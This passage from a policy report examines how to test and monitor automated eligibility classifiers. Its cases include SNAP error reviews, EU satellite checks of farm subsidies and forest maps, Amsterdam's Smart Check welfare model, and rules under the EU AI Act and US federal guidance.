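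This is an extreme case, and most review tools are meant to help staff correct payments. But CBPP (2026), a progressive research group that opposes the cuts, reports that some states have tried to reduce errors partly by making it harder for eligible families to get benefits.

Early figures from Ohio are worrying. According to NCDHHS, the state's self-reported payment error rate was 8.58 per cent from October 2024 to February 2025 and 5.65 per cent in the same months a year later. Its case and procedural error rate rose from 32.90 to 68.84 per cent between those periods. The increase may come largely from faulty notices, and federal staff had not yet corrected either set of figures. Other states have lowered both rates. Missouri's payment error rate fell from 10.78 to 5.54 per cent and its case and procedural error rate from 23.45 to 17.10 per cent, so a state can cut payment errors without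 making more faulty denials. Anyone judging a state's new tool should look at both rates, and preferably also at the share of denials where the decision itself was wrong.

### Training tools on the reviews that judge them

Quality control reviews are an obvious source of training data because they come from random samples and their labels rest on better evidence than ordinary case decisions. Digital Government Hub's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), a modelling study by the Better Government Lab, used the public review files for 2017 to 2023 to predict which cases have errors. Households whose benefit was close to the maximum had more errors above the tolerance. High housing costs relative to income also helped to predict errors, perhaps because they can point to unreported income. Self-employed people often had small errors but were less likely than employees to have errors above the tolerance.

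The public files cover only households that turned out to be eligible, so a model trained on them has no examples of payments to households that should have received nothing, the error an eligibility classifier most needs to find. States can avoid this problem by using their own complete files. But those files use the same definition of an error as the official rate, so a model trained on paid cases will learn to find overpayments and underpayments above the tolerance but not wrongful denials.

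When the state then cites a lower payment error rate as evidence that the tool works, the test misses the same errors as the training data. If state reviewers routinely count gifts as income by mistake, the tool and next year's reviews will make the same mistake, and the federal re-review can expose it only if federal staff do not make it too.

New samples each year keep the test cases separate from the training cases, but a successful model can still distort later training data. Once staff start correcting the errors a model predicts, those errors become rare in new samples, and a model retrained only on recent reviews could learn that such cases are unlikely to contain errors. The state can prevent this by recording what the model flagged and what staff changed.

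Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, trained a risk model on reviews from fiscal 2022 and 2023 and tested it on reviews from 2024. He then simulated a check before payment, in which staff reviewed the riskiest cases, specific discrepancies flagged by a language model, or a combination of the two. The combination brought payment error rates below 6 per cent in 26 of the 27 states (counting Washington, DC) with rates at or above that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combination and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much.

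The simulation did not test a real language model. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80 per cent of the errors visible in a case file, that 80 per cent of its flags would be right, and that checking a flag would take half as long as an ordinary check of one part of a case. In the simulation, AI flags alone could bring the error rates of 14 to 27 states below 6 per cent, depending on which kinds of error he assumed the AI could detect. His starting rates were too low because the public files leave out ineligible households. He also did not measure wrongful denials.

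A state that brought its true rate just below 6 per cent could still face the charge. With a standard error of 1.1 points, a state with a true rate of 5.9 per cent would have a 46 per cent chance of an official rate above 6 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of avoiding the charge, it would need a true rate of about 4.6 per cent.

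## Satellite classifiers that decide compliance: European farm payments and forest rules

SNAP reviewers recalculate benefits for only a sample of households, and their findings don't directly affect the rest. For EU farm subsidies, software uses satellite images to label every parcel of land a farmer declares, and a "non-compliant" label can reduce the payment. The map label is very nearly the eligibility decision itself, so map makers' terms need less translation here than they do for benefit claims.

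The subsidies come from the Common Agricultural Policy, which takes up more than a third of the EU budget and pays farmers mostly according to how much land they have. The European Court of Auditors' *Data in the Common Agricultural Policy* (2022) puts the policy's spending for 2014 to 2020 at €408 billion.

### From one farmer in twenty to every parcel

Under the older system, computers cross-checked all applications against databases, but inspectors checked the land of only about 5 per cent of farmers each year. From 2018, national authorities could replace those inspections with continuous satellite checks. Five countries did so in 2020 and ten in 2021, when the checks covered 13.1 per cent of the area receiving direct payments. The EU made satellite monitoring compulsory from 1 January 2023, although countries could wait until 2024 to get their systems fully running.

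The change replaced a few thorough checks with many shallow ones. An inspector who walks a field will usually label it correctly, but most farmers were never inspected. A classifier covers everyone, so even a low error rate affects many people. Ireland has about 1.1 million declared parcels, so an error that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would affect about 11,000 parcels.

### How a parcel gets its label

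Each year the farmer completes an online map that the agency has pre-filled with what it knows about the land. The farmer outlines each parcel and declares how it will be used, and the system can warn of a likely mistake before the farmer submits the application.

Satellites then take images of the parcel all year. The Irish Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's guide for farmers, *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021), explains that new images arrive every three to five days from two kinds of Sentinel satellite. The EU operates these satellites, and their data are free. Sentinel-2 takes optical images, which show how green a field is. Sentinel-1 sends out microwaves and measures how strongly the ground reflects them, so an abrupt change in the reflection may mean the farmer has ploughed.

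Software turns the images into a curve for each parcel. A common measure of greenness is the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI):

NDVI = (near-infrared − red) / (near-infrared + red)

Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and absorb red light. If a meadow reflects 45 per cent of the near-infrared and 5 per cent of the red, its NDVI is 0.8. After mowing, the figures might be 30 and 12 per cent, which would lower the NDVI to about 0.43. A **marker** is a rule that detects a pattern such as this drop. If a scheme requires mowing between June and September, a large enough drop in those months counts as evidence that the farmer mowed. To identify crops, agencies can instead train a machine learning model on the NDVI curves of many fields, since maize and wheat green up and ripen at different times.

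In Ireland, each parcel receives a coloured flag. Green means compliant, yellow means the evidence is inconclusive and needs more processing, and red means the department considers the parcel non-compliant and may reduce the payment. The yellow flag is sensible because it keeps inconclusive cases from being forced into a pass or a fail. Many benefit classifiers lack such a category.

Clouds block Sentinel-2's view, which the Irish department calls a considerable challenge. Microwaves pass through clouds, but they reveal ploughing and harvesting much better than grazing or mowing, which leave some vegetation on the ground. If a farmer mows just before three cloudy weeks, the grass may have grown back by the next clear image, and the software could classify the field as unmown.

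### Notice and correction before a penalty

EU rules provide for the monitoring system to warn farmers, and for farmers to amend their applications up to a final date. A farmer who receives a warning can correct a mistaken declaration or, if the mowing deadline has not passed, mow the field. A farmer who believes the software is wrong can send a geotagged photo, which records the phone's location. The rules allow agencies to use such photos as evidence alongside satellite data.

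This procedure is much fairer than Robodebt because the farmer hears about the problem in the same season, often while the crop is still in the ground. Robodebt asked people for payslips from years earlier. The photo also gives the agency evidence the classifier did not have, whereas rejected applicants for the South African grant could appeal but not submit anything new.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172* (2022), countries may also apply smaller penalties than usual when they use satellite monitoring to detect breaches of the environmental and other standards that farmers must meet to receive full payments. Unintentional breaches with no significant consequences carry no penalty, however the agency discovers them.

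The procedure still leaves farmers to correct wrong flags. Suppose the running example's 10,000 flagged claims were parcels, 4,000 of them wrongly flagged. If farmers sent convincing photos for 85 per cent of the wrongly flagged parcels, they would have to visit 3,400 parcels to take the photos and would still lose money on the other 600. The procedure also does not catch parcels that the software wrongly passed.

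Corrections can also hide the classifier's mistakes. If the software mistakes a farmer's soybeans for maize, the farmer might change the declaration to maize to avoid an argument, and the wrong flag would then look correct in the record. EU rules require agencies to record whether each change to an application followed a warning from the monitoring system, an action by the farmer or something else. A validator can therefore pick out the amended parcels in the sample and check what was really growing on them.

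### The yearly quality assessment

Every country must assess its monitoring system each year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2026, sets the current rules. The country draws a representative sample of parcels and works out the right answer for each from images taken in the same year or, where necessary, a visit. The images must be good enough to give conclusive results about the situation on the ground. From this sample the country calculates

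- the errors caused by incorrect decisions, in hectares
- the number of parcels that the system found non-compliant, and the number that still did not meet the conditions after the final date for amendments.

Reviewers use the same sample for a second check, measuring whether each parcel is as large as the farmer declared. Using one sample prevents double counting. If the system wrongly passed a parcel that was declared as 4 hectares but measures 3.8, the decision error already covers the whole parcel, so adding the missing 0.2 hectares would count them twice.

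Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148*, the country then combines the two results to estimate the error in the hectares it reports to the European Commission. It must propose remedies for any deficiencies. If serious deficiencies recur for a second year without improvement, the Commission must request an action plan.

This is more than most benefit agencies do. The assessment happens every year, covers passed parcels as well as flagged ones, and has consequences when the result is poor. It also breaks down errors by scheme and eligibility condition, so an agency can see which rule the software handles badly.

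The main purpose, however, is to get the reported totals right, and the measures reflect that. The regulation requires a figure for incorrect decisions but does not require countries to separate wrongly passed hectares from wrongly flagged ones. It also does not specify whether one may offset the other, and it sets no maximum error rate. The older yearly check of the register of farm parcels, which the European Commission and member states have run since 2010, does compare results with fixed quality limits.

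Counting in hectares can also hide errors on small farms. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 parcels contains 200 small ones of 0.3 hectares and 800 large ones of 5 hectares:

| | Small parcels | Large parcels | All parcels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels in the sample | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Share of parcels with a wrong decision | 20% | 1% | 4.8% |
| Hectares with a wrong decision | 12 | 40 | 52 |
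| Share of hectares with a wrong decision | 20% | 1% | 1.3% |

Only 1.3 per cent of the land is mislabelled, but one small parcel in five has the wrong label. Publishing the shares of land and of parcels that are mislabelled, by parcel size, would show this difference. The reviewers have already collected the data needed to do so.

Since 2026 the assessment has covered only "monitorable" conditions, those that satellite and photo data can check. Schemes without any such condition drop out. The Commission made this change to reduce farm visits and the burden on farmers. But because the other conditions are not assessed, a good result does not mean that farmers are meeting all the conditions of a scheme. This gap matters more because countries may also take the assessment into account when they show that they control payments properly.

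The reference labels can also contain the same errors as the software's decisions. When an agency's software makes a decision from a geotagged photo, reviewers may check it by looking at the same photo. If the photo shows the wrong corner of the field, both will be wrong. The country that runs the system also assesses it and sends the report to the Commission. The article on that report does not require the country to publish it, so a farmer with a red flag may have no way to learn how often red flags are wrong.

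### Small fields and similar crops

An early European Commission proposal to replace inspections with satellites listed small parcels among the things to assess. Small parcels are difficult because they contain few whole pixels. A square field of 0.1 hectares is about 32 metres across. If a grid of 10-metre pixels runs parallel to its sides, usually only four pixels lie entirely inside the field, and those along its edges mix its crop with neighbouring vegetation. A square field of half a hectare usually contains 36 whole pixels.

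*Integrating Farmer Declarations with Satellite-Derived Crops Classifications*, by Assouline, Loudjani and colleagues, is a study from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It compares farmers' declarations with a satellite crop map of Europe in parts of Italy and France. One soybean parcel of 0.1 hectares lay beside a large potato field, and the map labelled the whole parcel as potatoes. The researchers attribute the mismatch to an error in the map and suggest treating automated checks of parcels under half a hectare as potentially unreliable.

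Some crops were much harder to tell apart than others. The table shows how often the map agreed with the farmer, pixel by pixel, in two small areas.

| | Ferrara province, Italy | Central Burgundy, France |
|---|---|---|
| Parcels compared | 304 | 292 |
| All crops | 77% | 90.7% |
| Rapeseed | 99.9% | 95% |
| Soybeans | 50.9% | 70.7% |
| Other well-recognised crops | Maize, 99% | Sunflower, 99%; barley, 98% |
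| Other poorly recognised crops | Wheat, 82.5% | Dry pulses, 47.5% |

In Ferrara, farmers declared 9,194 pixels as soybeans, and the map labelled 2,637 of them as rapeseed. An agency that used this map to flag parcels would suspect soybean growers far more often than maize growers.

These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy. The researchers had no independent reference labels, and a mismatch may mean that the farmer made a mistake, that the map is wrong, or that the two describe different times. They compared the parcels visible in one map view, which is not a random sample, so the figures do not apply to either region as a whole. Their conclusion gives an overall agreement of 92 to 94 per cent, which is higher than the figure for either area. The comparison also tested a crop map, not the software that decides payments, and it excluded grassland, where cloud and the limits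 of radar cause the most trouble.

Assouline and colleagues show how an agency might distinguish a farmer's mistake from a map error. They plotted the average NDVI curve over the season for the 41 of 50 soybean parcels in Burgundy that matched the map. One of the nine mismatched parcels, a large field mapped as maize, followed this curve until July and then began to look like maize. They consider it a strong candidate for a wrong declaration.

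They are similarly confident about another parcel, which the map labelled entirely as dry pulses and which lay among fields of dry pulses. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because every pixel in a parcel can carry the same wrong label, as in the potato case, and dry pulses were the crop on which map and farmers agreed least. Their confidence categories are a reasonable way to choose which fields to inspect first, but an agency would need to visit a random sample of mismatches to find out how many are farmers' mistakes.

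### The deforestation regulation and its 2020 baseline

The EU is about to use satellite evidence to check farmers it does not subsidise. Its deforestation regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if producing them did not turn forest into farmland after 31 December 2020, and they must supply the coordinates of the land where the goods were produced. Producers must also have followed local law, and wood must come from forests not degraded in certain ways since that date.

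After several delays, the rules are due to take effect on 30 December 2026, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). Large and medium-sized firms and small timber businesses already covered by an older law must comply from that date, according to Wood Central's *Timber Faces Its EUDR Deadline a Full Year Before Every Trade*. The smallest firms in other sectors have until 30 June 2027.

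To judge whether someone cleared a forest after 2020, a company needs to know where the forest was in 2020. The JRC has made a global map for this purpose, GFC2020, with 10-metre pixels. Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026, *GFC2020*) built its second version from 35 existing datasets. They began with all land that had trees in about 2020, added areas where trees were likely to grow back after logging or fire, and removed land that did not meet the legal definition of forest.

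Under that definition, a forest is an area larger than half a hectare with trees taller than 5 metres, or able to reach that height, and canopy over more than 10 per cent of the land. Land used mainly for farming does not count, whatever its tree cover. A cocoa farm under tall shade trees is therefore not a forest, although it can look very much like one from above.

### How accurate the forest map is

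The map's accuracy assessment is close to what the CEOS protocol recommends. The JRC reused 21,752 sampled locations that other researchers had drawn for an earlier land cover map, and experts labelled each one again under the new definition of forest. The original sample had 149 strata, and the analysts weighted the results to account for them. Most of the 13 first-round experts came from the JRC, which had also made the map. A second group, mostly outsiders, then relabelled 4,000 locations without seeing the first labels. These included every location where the first expert had reported low confidence, plus a random selection of the others.

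Bourgoin and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91.5 per cent. For forest, user's accuracy is 82 per cent and producer's accuracy 91.8 per cent, so almost one in five places mapped as forest is something else. The two groups of experts agreed with each other 92.8 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the map agreed with the reference labels. Some of the map's apparent errors may therefore be the experts' errors, though the second group rechecked all the doubtful locations, so agreement on a typical location was probably higher.

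The errors also inflate the total forest area. The map shows 4,562 million hectares. Correcting this with the two accuracy rates for forest gives about 4,075 million, close to the figure that countries report to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

The map's accuracy varies by region. In Africa, 24.6 per cent of the mapped forest is not forest, about twice the rate in Asia (12.5 per cent). In Oceania, the map misses a quarter of the forest, compared with 2.6 per cent in Russia. Colditz, Verhegghen and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020*, found clusters of errors in open, dry forests, such as those in eastern Brazil and central Australia, where sparse forest is hard to tell from shrubland.

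The JRC has since released a third version. Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* that it is more accurate and matches the UN total very closely. The regional and crop figures here are for the second version.

The JRC was less careful with a companion map that separates primary, naturally regenerating and planted forest, a distinction that matters for the rules on wood. It released a preliminary version in December 2024. NCASI (2025), a research body for the forest products industry, objected that the Commission had provided no information on the map's accuracy, although errors could affect American producers' exports. NCASI's members have an interest in the matter, but the CEOS protocol supports the objection.

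### Cocoa, coffee and rubber farms that look like forest

Questions under the regulation will mostly concern farms, so the most relevant error is the map labelling an existing farm as forest. Among the sampled locations where experts found trees in agricultural use, the map labelled about 20 per cent as forest. This percentage is unweighted, so it describes the sample and is not a global estimate.

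Bourgoin and colleagues also compared their map, GFC2020, with newer maps of particular crops. In places rated at least 90 per cent likely to be plantations in 2020, GFC2020 showed forest on 6 per cent of the cocoa area in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, 7 per cent of the oil palm area worldwide and 31 per cent of the rubber area in eight countries and regions. The crop maps contain errors too, so these figures are estimates of possible mistakes. They probably understate the problem, because these places are the easy cases and the overlap grew when the researchers included less certain ones.

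Shade-grown crops are the hardest to map. The JRC excluded 578 million hectares of tree cover from the forest class, but only 2.45 million of those under its rule for spotting crops grown under trees. Bourgoin and colleagues acknowledge that maps still greatly underestimate the extent of such farming. The map's last processing step also turns any gap of less than half a hectare within a large forest into forest, so a 0.3-hectare cocoa plot surrounded by trees will appear as forest whatever the satellites recorded there.

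Few farms are likely to stand on newly cleared land, so most flags could be wrong. Suppose a buyer checks 10,000 plots of each crop, and farmers cleared forest for 1 per cent of them after 2020. The buyer flags every plot that the map shows as forest in 2020. For simplicity, suppose also that the map catches every recently cleared plot and that its errors affect whole plots at the rates above.

| Crop | Recently cleared plots flagged | Older plots wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
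|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 100 | 594 | 14% |
| Oil palm | 100 | 693 | 13% |
| Rubber | 100 | 3,069 | 3% |

A careful buyer would then look for signs of tree loss since 2020. This would clear many of the wrongly flagged plots, because a rubber stand planted in 2005 may have lost no trees in that time. But it would not clear a plot where the farmer had felled old rubber trees after 2020 and replanted, because that plot would seem to have lost its forest.

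### A map with no legal force

Use of the GFC2020 map is voluntary, companies may choose other sources, and the map is not legally binding, so formally it cannot block a sale by itself. Whether a plot overlaps with mapped forest does not automatically determine whether it complies with the rules. Bourgoin and colleagues advise companies to add local maps of known accuracy, geotagged photos or visits, and warn that a map can be fully accurate for a single plot only if it was made for that small area.

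They regard missed forest as the more serious error, because a company could then overlook a real risk. Places wrongly mapped as forest should cause only extra checks, which will probably correct the mistake. This is a fair judgement for a company that wants to obey the law, but it relies on the company paying for those checks. A chocolate maker with plenty of suppliers may find it cheaper to drop the doubtful farms, and their farmers would lose the sale without a decision by any authority.

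A company that is free to choose its evidence could also try several forest maps until one cleared a suspicious plot. *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools* (2025) evaluated 21 public datasets that a company might use. Such maps can disagree, and Bourgoin and colleagues found that the GFC2020 map agreed with several regional and national maps on only 66 to 87 per cent of forest cover. Inspectors could guard against selective use of maps by asking which ones a company consulted and how accurate each is for that crop and country.

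Cocoa growers have much weaker protection than the EU's own farmers. The Irish department writes to the person whose parcel it has flagged and can accept a correction in the same season. The deforestation regulation makes the company responsible for investigating, and the grower may never learn that a map caused a rejection. The JRC considers users' feedback when it revises the map, but a correction in the next version will not help someone whose harvest is for sale now. Buyers could adopt the European procedure voluntarily by showing growers the flagged plot and accepting dated photos, planting records or a visit from the cooperative before they decide.

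The JRC could make those decisions easier by measuring accuracy for each crop and country, as it already does for continents. Visiting about 150 randomly chosen cocoa plots that the map shows as forest would be enough to estimate the share of wrong flags in one country to within 8 percentage points. The 21,752 locations in the public reference data cover the whole world, so they are spread too thinly to include that many cocoa farms in Ghana.

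## Deciding on use and checking after launch

Before the reviews begin, officials should write down how accurate the classifier must be for each class if the agency is to use it. If they wait for the results, they will be tempted to choose a standard that the software meets, especially if the agency has already paid for it. Similarly, Tyukavina and colleagues describe how the Global Climate Observing System publishes minimum and target levels for features of satellite maps, such as resolution and how often they are updated, so that anyone can compare a new map against them.

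### Setting the requirement

Suppose the agency in the running example requires at least 60 per cent of flags to be correct. This threshold is a judgement about harm, because with six correct flags for every four wrong ones, flagging does more good than harm only if a wrong flag is less than 1.5 times as bad as a missed ineligible claim.

The reviews give an estimated user's accuracy of 60 per cent, plus or minus 5.6 points. The true figure could be as low as 54.4 per cent, so the classifier does not meet the requirement. The agency should always compare the requirement with the unfavourable end of the interval. If it used the estimate instead, a classifier that was right only 58 per cent of the time would pass by chance in about one assessment in four.

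This test is strict when the sample is small. With 300 reviews of flagged claims, at least 197 of the flags have to be correct. A classifier whose flags are right 65 per cent of the time would pass only 43 per cent of assessments of that size, but 91 per cent of assessments with 1,000 reviews.

Testing a requirement for passed claims takes even more reviews. If the agency accepts no more than 2 per cent of passed claims being ineligible, the running example fails again, because the estimate is 1 per cent but the interval extends to 2.9 per cent. With 300 reviews, a classifier meets the requirement only if reviewers find at most one ineligible claim. A classifier with a true rate of 1 per cent would meet it about one time in five. With about 1,500 reviews, it would meet it nearly nine times in ten.

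A good classifier can still fail the test. If the whole interval is below the requirement, the agency should reject the classifier. If the requirement lies inside the interval, as it does here, the agency can review more claims, or use the flags only where a mistake does little harm, such as in deciding which files caseworkers open first. If it reviews more claims, it should set the number in advance, because testing again after every batch would give a poor classifier repeated chances to pass.

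### Comparing the software with staff

Officials also need to know how accurate the existing process is. The fairest comparison has caseworkers screen the same 600 claims in their usual way, without seeing the classifier's labels. Suppose they flag 150 of the 180 ineligible claims and 90 of the 120 eligible ones that the classifier flagged. Among the claims it passed, they flag one of the three ineligible claims and nine of the 297 eligible ones. With the usual weights, the results are:

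| | Staff | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims caught | 5,300 | 6,000 |
| Eligible claims flagged | 5,700 | 4,000 |
| User's accuracy, ineligible | 48% | 60% |
| Producer's accuracy, ineligible | 77% | 87% |

The classifier looks better on every measure, but 2,700 of the staff's estimated wrong flags are extrapolated from nine sampled claims. The 95 per cent interval for the difference in wrong flags runs from about −100 to 3,500, which narrowly includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance.

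A classifier can be more accurate than the staff and still fall short of the required accuracy. Officials then have to choose between two processes that are both too inaccurate, and if they keep the old one, its errors will harm people too.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced that choice in 2023. Caseworkers there screen each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications.

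The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

In 2022 the city tested the first version on about a year of recent applications. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports published four ways to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this version:

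| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The shares flagged are so high that these figures probably come from past investigations rather than ordinary applications. The city chose to equalise the third measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

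To do this, it changed the weight of each training case. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in the city's internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the change put them at a greater disadvantage.

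The live pilot lasted three or four months and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check flagged more applications than staff had and was no better at finding the ones with errors. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, the reverse of the first version's bias.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold for a flag was too low, because cases worth investigating were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the change in bias is harder to explain.

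Some of the gap between men and women may have been chance. If the pilot had equal numbers of each and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that 80 men and 98 women were wrongly flagged, which is within ordinary sampling variation. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 6,400 applications, or a year or more at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months.

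The city stopped Smart Check in November 2023. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Requiring the unfavourable end of an interval to pass sets the same burden of proof, which is right when a wrong flag can bring an investigator to someone's home. The stronger reason to stop was that the model had failed at its main purpose. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

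It is unclear how well the pilot compared the model with staff. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old screening entirely, which made a comparison impossible. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, may explain the difference. It describes an employee checking the applications the model flagged, which differs from screening all of them independently.

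Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias before the pilot, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an ethical AI consultant, asks why AI systems are held to a higher standard than people. One answer is that a city can correct its staff without buying software, but Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias.

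The register entry lists Smart Check as out of use. It still claims that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing applications to investigate, and it gives no results from the pilot.

### A standing random sample

A pilot covers only a few months, so an agency that launches a classifier should keep sampling. In the running example, it could review 25 flagged and 25 passed claims chosen at random every month, or 600 a year. Reviewing the passed claims is essential because nothing else would reveal a rise in missed claims.

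Reviewing one month's 25 flags estimates user's accuracy only to within about 20 percentage points, so a single bad month is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen. Three months of reviews narrow the margin to about 11 points. In the meantime, the agency can track the number of flags without any extra reviews. If the flagged share of claims jumps from 10 to 13 per cent, it should bring extra reviews forward.

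The agency also needs to write a rule before launch for when to suspend the classifier and what to do instead. Otherwise, officials who depend on the software will have to improvise while wrong flags accumulate.

An agency can follow the CEOS stages when it checks a classifier after launch. A map reaches stage 4 only when its makers repeat the assessment for new releases, even if only the data are new. For example, University of Maryland researchers used one model to map the world's tree cover in several different years, and after assessing the 2019 map, they also assessed those for 2000 and 2020. Few map makers reach stage 4, largely because nobody funds the repeated checks, so an agency should budget for its own checks every year.

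How much work a change requires depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the agency can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the software | The reviewed claims, with their original weights | Run the new version on them, and review extra claims whose label has changed |
| New legal rule | The facts that reviewers recorded | Apply the new rule to those facts |
| Different caseload, such as after a recession | The reviewers' manual | Draw and review a new sample |

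The agency should also keep the reference labels from the vendor, so that nobody can tune a new version to them.

### Distorted records and changing behaviour

A classifier can distort the records used to train its successor. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, 500 of them ineligible. The software flags more people in the first district, so investigators check 800 people there and 200 in the second. If the software does no better than chance within each district, they find 40 ineligible people in the first and 10 in the second. If the agency trains its next model on all claimants and counts everyone without a finding as eligible, the first district will appear four times as risky, and the new model will flag even more people there.

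A random sample from each district would show that 5 per cent of its claimants are ineligible. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), advice prompted by Rotterdam's fraud model, recommends combining risk profiles with random samples and expert selection to break feedback loops.

Simple rules need checking too. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency for student finance used a rule-based risk profile to help choose which students to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the profile contributed to indirect discrimination, and sets out a method for detecting bias without demographic data, which many agencies lack.

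Claimants also change their behaviour once they learn what triggers a flag. Suppose the classifier in the running example stops flagging 1,000 of the 6,000 ineligible claimants it used to catch, because they now split their deposits between accounts. User's accuracy falls from 60 to 56 per cent and missed claims rise from 900 to 1,900. An agency that looked only at the number of flags would see a fall of 10 per cent and might conclude that ineligible claims had become rarer.

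Honest claimants also change their behavior to avoid being flagged. A South African whose brother sends her money for his children's shoes might ask for cash instead, so that the deposit doesn't make her fail the bank test. An agency may have good reason to keep its exact thresholds private, but that doesn't justify keeping its error rates secret, because error rates don't reveal which deposits cause a flag.

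### A one-page report

The CEOS protocol lists what map makers should report about their sampling, response design and analysis. The page below adapts that list to the running example, with invented details about the reviews.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2 of the classifier; caseworkers check every flag |
| Population | All 100,000 claims labelled in the year, including denied and withdrawn claims but not people who never applied |
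| Sample | Random within each stratum: 300 of 10,000 flagged claims and 300 of 90,000 passed claims |
| Reviewers | Two per claim, working separately from payslips and bank statements, without seeing the label; they agreed on 94% of claims and settled the rest by discussion |
| Requirements set in advance | At least 60% of flags correct and at most 2% of passed claims ineligible, at the unfavourable end of each interval |
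| Error table | Flagged: 6,000 ineligible, 4,000 eligible. Passed: 900 ineligible, 89,100 eligible |
| Estimates with 95% intervals | Flags correct: 60% (54.4–65.6). Passed claims ineligible: 1% (0.2–2.9). Ineligible claims caught: 87% (about 70–97). Eligible claims flagged: 4.3% (3.7–4.9) |
| Deviations from the plan | Reviewers could not reach 41 claimants and relied on documents |
| Decision | Neither requirement met; flags only set the order in which caseworkers open files; 700 more reviews of flagged claims due by June |

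Agencies will be tempted to leave out the deviations, but readers need them to judge whether the intervals are too narrow.

Map makers should also publish the reviewed sample, but an agency cannot publish people's bank statements. Amsterdam partly solved this problem by running Lighthouse Reports' tests on its own computers and handing over only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. An agency should therefore keep the exact sample, labels and software version used for every figure it publishes.

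### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act treats software that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. Developers must make such a system appropriately accurate, state its accuracy in the instructions for use, and monitor it after launch. But the Act does not set a minimum accuracy or require agencies to test the system on a random sample of their own cases.

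These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, the National Law Review reports. The law firm Cooley notes that this amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The 2024 Act gave systems that public authorities already used until August 2030.

Another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), adds that the amendment extends the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias. That could help agencies that now know too little about their claimants to compare error rates by group. A simple profile like the Dutch one for students may fall outside the Act, because the Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people.

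In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, whether or not a person oversees them. The memorandum gave agencies a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them and offering people a way to appeal. Agencies must stop using systems that fall short, unless they grant a waiver. The memorandum does not set an accuracy level either, and because it binds federal agencies, it does not generally apply to a tool that a state such as Michigan buys for its own staff.

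### Medicare's AI pilot

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Since January 2026, Medicare patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private companies assess the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, planned to measure accuracy. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists figures that CMS may require from the companies, such as the numbers of approvals and denials, the time taken, and how often a company reverses its own denials. Like appeals, reversals reveal only the wrong denials that somebody contested, not wrong approvals.

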